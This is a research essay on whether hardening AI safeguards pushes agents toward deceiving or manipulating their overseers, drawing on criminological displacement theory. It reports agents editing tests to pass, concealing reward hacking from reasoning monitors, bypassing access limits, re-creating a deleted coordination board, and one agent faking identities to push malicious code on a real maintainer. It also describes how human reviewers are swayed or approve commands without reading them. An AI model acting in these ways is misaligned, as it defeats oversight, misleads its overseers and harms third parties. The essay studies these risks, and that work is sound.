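In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether agents behave differently when they might be caught. They adapted the ImpossibleBench method to 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to recognise palindromes regardless of punctuation, but the faulty test expected it to reject a palindrome containing commas. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted an agent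 as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the faulty test.

Five models attempted every task under three levels of pressure. In half of the 600 episodes, the instructions included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards. They later tested two more models in the same way.

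| Model | Cheated without the auditor note | Cheated with the auditor note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 41 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 57 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Across the five registered models, the note reduced the odds of cheating by about 40%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase. The effect was not statistically significant, with or without a correction for testing several hypotheses. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 cheated much less with the note, while Qwen and DeepSeek hardly changed. These comparisons between models were exploratory, so the differences are tentative.

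Qwen and DeepSeek did take account of the auditor in their reasoning. With the note, the share of cheating episodes in which the model considered detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. One Qwen agent edited the test file anyway and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary. The note seems to have prompted the agent to prepare an excuse rather than to stop. This is only one episode, and the agent never submitted a report, but it suggests that mentioning an overseer could direct a model's attention towards that person.

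Actual penalties during training may have a similar problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave. They compare this to "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders change how they offend because of the threat of punishment. They don't claim that the two share a mechanism, but the practical risk is similar.

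### Legitimate ways out

Some addicted burglars who met an obstacle borrowed money instead of breaking in somewhere else. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a permitted way to stop, refuse or report that it cannot do a task. If the agent was breaking rules only to complete its task, this option may remove its reason for breaking them.

Another result from Ozer and Nti supports this. In a further 280 episodes with all seven models, they added a sentence explaining that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and a short statement that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No agent cheated, and in 279 episodes the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the problem. Under matching conditions without the addition, the five models that had cheated did so 88% of the time.

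The added wording both settled which instruction took priority and gave the models a way out, so the experiment can't show which change reduced the cheating. Each model also had only 40 episodes, so even one that never cheated could have a true cheating rate as high as about 7%. But models with a strong independent motive to cheat probably wouldn't have stopped so completely. Most of them seem to have cheated because they resolved a conflict in their instructions badly.

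In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for human attention. This exit alone reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also had uneven effects. On one set of tasks, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of cases.

Clear limits can also stop more serious misconduct. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the model's decision from a point in the transcript, it interacted with the company's system in about 69% of replays, sometimes only by reading pages. The rate fell to zero when they added a firm note that access was prohibited. Evidence that the company was real, without any mention of permission, made almost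 no difference.

However, a model's option to quit a task has to work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own test exercise impossible and tried to abort. A fault in the testing software prevented it from quitting, so it carried on and eventually broke into a third party's machine. The hydraulic view of crime describes an agent that cannot stop working on an impossible task fairly well.

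These results are less relevant to a misaligned model with a lasting aim of its own. If its aim is to copy a confidential file out of its sandbox, permission to report that its assigned task is impossible doesn't help it do that. Such a model is more like a professional car thief than a joyrider, and an overseer is like the car owner who has the key.

Ozer and Nti didn't test that situation. Their auditor existed only as a sentence in the agents' instructions, and the agents couldn't contact anyone or ask for approval. Some agents did write misleading reports. In 101 of 467 cheating episodes, two AI judges agreed that the report presented rule-breaking code as though it followed the specification. But nobody based a decision on those reports, and the researchers never blocked one method to see whether the agents would adopt another. The experiment shows that many agents stop cheating when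 the rules are clear, but not whether a blocked agent would start to manipulate people.

### Many copies of one offender

Averages for human offenders combine people who respond differently. After a failed burglary, some of the burglars Bennett and Wright studied went elsewhere and others gave up. In the worked example, only the 40 offenders with some experience of deceiving people switched. If all 100 had been equally experienced, either all or none would have switched.

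Copies of an AI model are much more alike than burglars are, because they share the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds) and therefore the same skills and tendencies. If deceiving an overseer is worthwhile for one copy, it should be worthwhile for any other copy in the same position. On this argument, when a developer closes a technical route, either nearly every blocked copy will try to deceive the overseer or hardly any will. The partial displacement that criminologists report would be a poor forecast in both cases.

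A little probability makes this more precise. Let p be the chance, as far as the developer knows, that a blocked copy will switch, and let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' choices. The correlation is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always do the same. Among n copies, the expected number that switch is np whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

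If 100 copies each have a 40% chance of switching and are independent, the standard deviation is about 5, so the number that switch will nearly always be between 30 and 50. If the correlation between copies is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 35. If it is 1, either all the copies switch or none do, so a developer who planned for the average of 40 would always be wrong.

The similarity of the copies could also help overseers. They can predict how ninety copies will respond to an obstacle from how ten others did, more reliably than they could with burglars, provided that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. If overseers became somewhat better at spotting deception, all the copies might stop deceiving them at once, whereas among people only those already close to giving up would stop. If overseers became somewhat worse at it, all the copies could start.

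Some evidence suggests that copies of a model behave alike. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of one model attempted the same missions, and one failed 39.4% of them while the other failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%, which implies a correlation of about 0.92. Some of this correlation must arise because some missions were harder than others, since pairs of models from different companies also tended to fail together, though less strongly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Using several models may therefore make the response less uniform, but probably still less varied than a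 human population's.

Copies of a model that fail at the same task can still make different choices, because of small differences in what they read. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four copies to decide, without communicating, whether to join an activity that ideally a third of them would join. When all four copies of GPT-6 Sol saw the same identification number, 91% of groups were unanimous, compared with 19% expected by chance. When each copy saw a different random number, the results were close to those of independent choices. When the copies saw no number, 39% of groups were unanimous, not much more than the 33% expected by chance, even though all four copies had identical instructions.

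So agents with the same weights and instructions don't always make the same choice, though sharing an irrelevant detail can lead them to do so. But the agents in that experiment had no strong reason to prefer either answer. A misaligned model that clearly stood to gain from deceiving its overseer would have less reason to vary its choice.

Ozer and Nti's results are partly consistent with an all-or-none response. Three of their seven models cheated either never or every time, while the other four cheated between 65% and 86% of the time overall. These intermediate rates might come from random variation, or from a model that always cheats on some tasks and never on others. Context also mattered. When a single note was added, Kimi K3 went from cheating almost every time to cheating less than half the time. So the response may be close to all-or-none only for a given model in a given situation.

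Even then, two runs from the same starting point can diverge, because a model usually generates text by randomly drawing each word from a set of likely ones. In another of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, a research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so the original run was a poor guide to what other copies would do.

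The largest example involves copies that were in contact with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, about 95% of which were copies of one model. Of the 533 agents active on a shared message board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% joined in. The agents were recruiting one another, so this nearly uniform behavior didn't come from independent responses to the same obstacle. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 ever used the board, and differences in what the copies came across kept most of them out.

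Because a model's outputs are sampled, its copies are less likely to all respond to a safeguard in the same way, but it is also harder for a developer to rely on them giving up. If a blocked model gives up 99 times in 100 and tries to deceive its overseer the other time, 10,000 such runs would produce about 100 attempts at deception. If the copies can communicate, a method that works for one may soon be available to the rest.

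## What have AI models done when a route was blocked?

When one route fails, AI agents have mostly tried another technical one. In one of Google's training runs, a model kept taking shortcuts but wrote about them less. A few agents have tried to manipulate people, but in the clearest case the technical safeguards around the agent were weak. No published experiment appears to have tested whether strengthening the safeguards around a model makes it manipulate people more often.

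### Another technical route

Transluce, an independent research lab, found that as early as March 2026, AI agents working on ordinary data-retrieval tasks were probing public data providers for security flaws when normal retrieval failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite these cases. The agents changed only their method of getting the data, which is tactical displacement. They weren't necessarily responding to a safeguard, since a request for data can fail because the provider refuses it or because a page has moved.

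Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has clearer examples. Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. It reached data that required an access token or a fee, and it used URL-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

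Somebody could presumably have granted Claude a token or relaxed the limits on its tool. The four kinds of behaviour that Anthropic lists don't include asking for that honestly or lying to get it.

The best example of agents switching methods after their route was actually blocked comes from OpenAI. The agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face had turned an internal software store into a message board, where they shared exploits, credentials and assignments for weeks. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating. This is displacement on any definition, because they replaced a working method they had lost. The article doesn't give message counts from before and after, so the displacement could have been partial or total.

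This pattern fits the crime analysts' rule about looking for the easiest change, which for an agent is usually another command. These cases are therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do once it ran out of technical alternatives. They also don't show how often blocked agents switch at all, because agents that stop rarely appear in incident reports.

### The same conduct, less openly

A model can also keep doing what its developer penalises while leaving fewer traces. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model was reward hacking, which means earning rewards through shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task. A penalty for these shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

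Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The first figure would be misleading by itself. As a rough calculation, if the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

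Google also did a comparison run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. The model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because models sometimes learn to cheat more as training goes on, even without a penalty.

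This is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the incidents, but it doesn't closely match the hypothesis. Training gradually changed the model by rewarding versions that mentioned their shortcuts less, whereas the hypothesis is about a model that meets an obstacle during a task and changes its plan. The model also didn't manipulate anyone, because no one was making decisions based on its reasoning. However, an overseer who did rely on that reasoning would have become easier to mislead, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

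### The attempt to manipulate a software maintainer

The most serious known attempt by an AI agent to manipulate people took place during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI was measuring how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. Each agent worked autonomously over many steps to find a protected piece of data. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

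Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took seventeen of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for anything connected with the simulated network it was trying to enter. It found a real open-source software project unrelated to the exercise, apparently mistook it for part of the task, and proposed a change containing malicious code. The change needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, so the agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press for approval. It also sent messages and files directly to people, some of them harmful.

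A member of the public then warned that the change contained malware. According to a timeline in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent denied the accusation under its first identity. It then posted an endorsement under a second identity that claimed to have reviewed the code, and planned to wait a few minutes so that the endorsement would look independent. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

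AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff terminated every run within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But they had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, and in several cases they thought the margin between failure and success was narrow.

### Willingness is not displacement

Stronger safeguards can't have caused this attempt, because internet access was open and the misuse filters were off. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

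The agent's route was blocked in a looser sense, because the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive methods. If so, a strong sandbox that makes a goal nearly impossible might have a similar effect. But in other runs, agents went beyond their limits even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI's public summary doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds of run, so we can't tell how much the mistake contributed.

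A model that is willing to manipulate people may or may not do so more often under stronger safeguards. The table gives invented rates of attempted manipulation per thousand tasks for four models.

| Model | Behind weak safeguards | Behind strong safeguards | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | No displacement |
| B | 20 | 60 | Displacement |
| C | 20 | 5 | Diffusion of benefits |
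| D | 0 | 20 | Displacement |

All four models are willing to manipulate people. A single incident behind weak safeguards, such as AISI's, rules out only D, which never manipulates anyone until it is blocked, and one behind strong safeguards would rule out none of the four. To tell them apart, researchers need the numbers for the same model under both weak and strong safeguards.

Mythos 5 put considerable effort into deceiving a stranger while working on a technical task, without being told to. That makes it harder to argue, as one could have before July 2026, that an AI agent with a technical goal would stick to technical methods because its training gave it no reason to do anything else. In the earlier model of what a route is worth, the human route was evidently worth more to Mythos 5 than stopping.

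Critics also object that the behaviour was hardly surprising. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. She thinks talk of rogue AI obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incidents more seriously because agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes, even though those developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Both could be right. A hacking exercise probably does make deception seem more appropriate to a model than office work would. But a misaligned model trying to get out of its sandbox would also be hacking, so evidence from hacking exercises is still relevant.

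### Replaying the decision

AISI was unsure how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious change. A simulator supplied the responses, so no further messages reached the outside world. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

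After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But even with all 16 additions, it continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. As in Anthropic's replays of its own incident, a plain prohibition worked much better than evidence about who would get hurt.

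Mythos 5's explanations bear more directly on displacement. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it argued in 26% of answers that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because every other way in looked blocked. In 34%, it made the related argument that the exercise must have a reliable solution. Järviniemi and colleagues reject both arguments as circular because they depend on the assumption that the maintainer was the intended way in.

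If that reasoning influenced what the model did, it suggests another way hardening could lead to manipulation. On the rational choice view, a blocked offender turns to a second route because it still offers some benefit. Under the model's reasoning, each blocked route would also make the remaining one seem more legitimate to it. An agent that assumes its task must be possible could treat a very secure system as a sign that somebody wants it to approach the staff.

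One reason for caution is that a model's explanation of its behaviour may not be what caused it. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably justifying a plan it already had, and all the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Another reason is that the argument makes more sense in an exercise, which normally has a solution, than in ordinary work, where tasks often turn out to be impossible.

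### A hundred blocked exercises

The same researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, again without the developers' misuse filters. Each exercise began with a summary of failed earlier attempts. The researchers recorded how far each model went toward attacking a software project outside the exercise. The stages they looked for included creating a false identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver malicious code.

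| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
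| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The behaviour in the July incident was clearly not isolated. But delivery of malicious code is only a rough measure of manipulation, because a model can influence a reviewer without delivering the code, or deliver it without trying to influence a reviewer. Opus 4.8, for example, created false identities in 27% of its runs and tried to influence a reviewer in 6%. It often ran out of room for its reasoning before the exercise ended, so it might have gone further if it had been given more room.

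Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of practical problems. In one Mythos 5 run, for example, the model failed to get an email address or an account from which to contact anyone. A model that stops for this kind of reason might well continue if contacting people were easier. Inside a company, an agent may already have an account and a way to message its overseers.

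Some of the agents in this test turned to people after their earlier attempts had failed, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the earlier attempts had failed in all 100 exercises. Without a matching set in which an ordinary technical route still worked, nobody can tell how many of the attacks were due to the failures.

### One added sentence

The closest thing to a comparison between safeguards is a related test of GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used the ten exercises that had most often led this model to go beyond its limits. The standard instructions listed certain parts of the network as in scope, but not the public internet. With these instructions, the model took unsanctioned action against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything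 not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

One sentence reduced the rate from 52% to 8%, with the same model and the same exercises. This comparison doesn't test hardening, because the sentence made the attack no harder or riskier and applied to every route outside the exercise, including deceiving outsiders. A tighter sandbox would make some routes harder without telling the agent whether it may mislead people. The comparison also concerns attacks on outside targets, so it doesn't show whether the model became more likely to mislead its own operator.

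The same test gives limited evidence of how a blocked agent approaches an overseer. In 82% of the runs in these ten exercises, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action. The other two OpenAI models in the test never asked. A developer would want an agent that is unsure of its limits to ask permission.

But whatever the agent asked, it received only a standard automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that message as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. It also justified the attack on other grounds, including that nobody had explicitly forbidden it and that no other route was left. We don't know what the agent would have done if a person had said no. Accepting the refusal would suggest that it posed little risk to its overseers, but rephrasing the request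 until somebody agreed would be the start of manipulation.

### Other cases involving people

In February 2026 a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. A blog post under the agent's name then attacked the maintainer for the decision. The agent may have been putting pressure on the person who blocked it, but its operator is unknown and could have told it to write the post or even written it. The case also differs from the hypothesis that stronger technical safeguards lead models to target people instead, because this agent needed the maintainer's approval from the start.

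During safety testing in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired online worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. But no one compared this with how the model behaved without a puzzle.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite simulated office tests from 2025 in which models sometimes blackmailed a fictional manager. The testers varied the models' goals and the threat of replacement, but not the strength of the safeguards. In more recent case studies, Anthropic describes models that steered a human coworker or coached a person acting on their behalf. These cases are closer to manipulating an overseer than the July incident was, because the people involved worked alongside the model. Anthropic chose them as concrete examples of abstract threats, so they show that such behavior is possible but not how its frequency changes with safeguards.

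### Why no published figure settles the matter

Even a large fall in how often models break out of their restrictions would not show whether they manipulate people more or less. Suppose a developer tests two models in the same sandbox, and the older one breaks out in 40% of scenarios and the newer one in only 4%. That would be an improvement in sandbox violations, but the newer model might deceive people less often, just as often, or more often than the older one.

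The comparison also would not test displacement, because the model changed rather than the sandbox. The fall in attempted delivery from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 in the 100 exercises has the same limitation.

Another obstacle is that serious attempts at manipulation are rare. If only the worst Mythos 5 run counts as one, AISI found a rate of roughly one in 43 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need nearly 1,000 runs with weak safeguards and as many with strong ones. AISI's exercise had 122 runs in total, across seven models. Tests designed to provoke manipulation would need fewer runs but would be less like ordinary work.

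The hardest problem may be that models often suspect a test and may then behave better than they would in actual use. In the 100 exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement was real.

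Suspicion can also bias results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. A model that thinks no real person is affected may be more willing to deceive, so it could attack more often in a simulation than in real use. Even so, the July incident is a reason not to dismiss bad behaviour on these grounds, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and then targeted them.

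These biases would not cancel out in a comparison of weak and strong safeguards if the strong ones made the model more suspicious, as an elaborate sandbox with one gullible reviewer might. Suppose that a model never manipulates anyone when it suspects a test. When it doesn't suspect one, it manipulates someone in 10% of tasks behind weak safeguards and 20% behind strong ones. If it suspects a test 20% of the time behind weak safeguards and 60% of the time behind strong ones, researchers will observe manipulation in 8% of tasks in both conditions, even though the strong safeguards doubled the rate when the model didn't suspect a test.

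Researchers usually learn about a model's suspicions and intentions from its written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable source. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Google's training run shows how this could affect a study of displacement. If stronger safeguards made a model mention its deceptions less, the recorded rate of manipulation could fall while the actual rate rose.

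A before-and-after comparison of AISI's own safeguard changes would be hard to interpret. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a reassessment of how staff design them. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September with these changes in place. It made them all at about the same time, and newer models have since replaced some of the old ones. The tighter controls also make it harder for agents to reach strangers on the internet, so attempts to manipulate outsiders could fall simply because agents can no longer contact them. The relevant figure would be the number of attempts to manipulate people an agent could still reach, who in a well-isolated exercise would mostly be AISI's own staff.

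## How easily are overseers swayed, and what protects them?

A model blocked by safeguards has more reason to deceive its overseer if deception usually works. In experiments, the best AI models persuade members of the public more effectively than skilled humans do. Trained reviewers may be harder to persuade, but many approve an agent's requests so routinely that it wouldn't need to persuade them. Efforts to make people more careful have had little success. Measures that still help after someone believes a lie look more promising, though the evidence for them is weaker.

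### AI against human persuaders

The most demanding comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a person in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI models shifted opinions by a further 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still less persuasive than it was.

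The advantage extended to small amounts of real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI model gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Earlier experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), support this explanation. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The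 methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An overseer may therefore find a long, detailed report convincing whether or not it is true.

Many approval decisions, unlike political opinions, have a right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with a quiz that paid people for correct answers. On each question, a persuader tried to steer the quiz taker toward either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, compared with 35.4% when a paid human did. Each question had only two options, so they would have chosen some of those wrong answers without any persuasion. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, unlike the human persuaders. An overseer who works with the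 same model for months might learn to distrust it too, but only after discovering some of its lies.

Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as steering someone toward a riskier investment fund, and compared it with one-sided information cards. Across 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. A monitor that counted manipulative phrases would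 therefore be a poor way to tell whether an overseer was being misled.

### From the public to trained reviewers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found that results like these vary a great deal with the setting. A security engineer should be harder to sway than a paid survey participant, because the engineer knows the subject, can inspect the code instead of taking the agent's word for it, and may have to answer for a bad decision. Knowledge alone may not be enough, since in the 2026 experiments AI still led human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

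Other differences favour the model. A political persuader often has to overcome an opinion someone has held for years, whereas an overseer may have no view about a request and want the work finished. Persuasion also fades, but usually only after an approved action would have taken place. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

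A 13-point shift on an opinion scale also doesn't mean that 13% more requests would be approved. Suppose a reviewer approves anything that seems at least 70% safe. A 13-point shift changes the decision only on requests that would otherwise have scored between 57 and 70. If few requests fall in that range, persuasion would change few decisions. But a model that can choose which requests to argue for could concentrate on the borderline ones.

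### When experts defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The best evidence of its effect on trained professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

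A misaligned model that did honest work for weeks could build the same kind of trust. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers made up the suggestions and included more errors than a working product probably would. But a suggested category alone swayed the radiologists, without any argument or pressure.

Supporting evidence can make bad advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with help from a language model. They resisted 92% of the model's incorrect recommendations when no citation seemed to support them, but only 35% when one did. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have read it more generously because they already agreed. Still, the result suggests that overseers may be easier to sway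 when an agent supplies the evidence for its own requests.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Someone reviewing an agent's work nearly always sees the agent's proposal first. Checking that proposal also takes effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when doing so meant extra work.

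*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect, with automation bias in its purest form occurring in only about 7% of pathology cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the errors worse. Radiologists and pathologists do similar work, so such a large difference suggests that how a system presents its advice matters as much as the user's profession.

### Approval without reading

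Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because if 99% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one of each tester's prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

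| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects. But nobody had disguised the commands or given a false reason for them.

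Reports from ordinary users also suggest that user approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

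Approval fatigue complicates the manipulation hypothesis, because a misaligned model has little reason to lie to a reviewer who approves 86% of dangerous commands. Stronger technical safeguards could then send more harmful requests to people without any rise in manipulation. A more careful reviewer might face more lies, because plain requests would stop working. That reviewer might still prevent more harm than the inattentive one.

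### Asking people to be more careful

Companies have spent heavily on training staff to recognise phishing (fraudulent messages designed to make someone click a link or reveal a password), but the evidence from a large hospital system is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated attacks on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training, which appeared on screen whenever someone clicked a bad link.

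Employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group, or about a tenth less in relative terms. The content of the message mattered much more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% on one about holiday policy. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no detectable difference.

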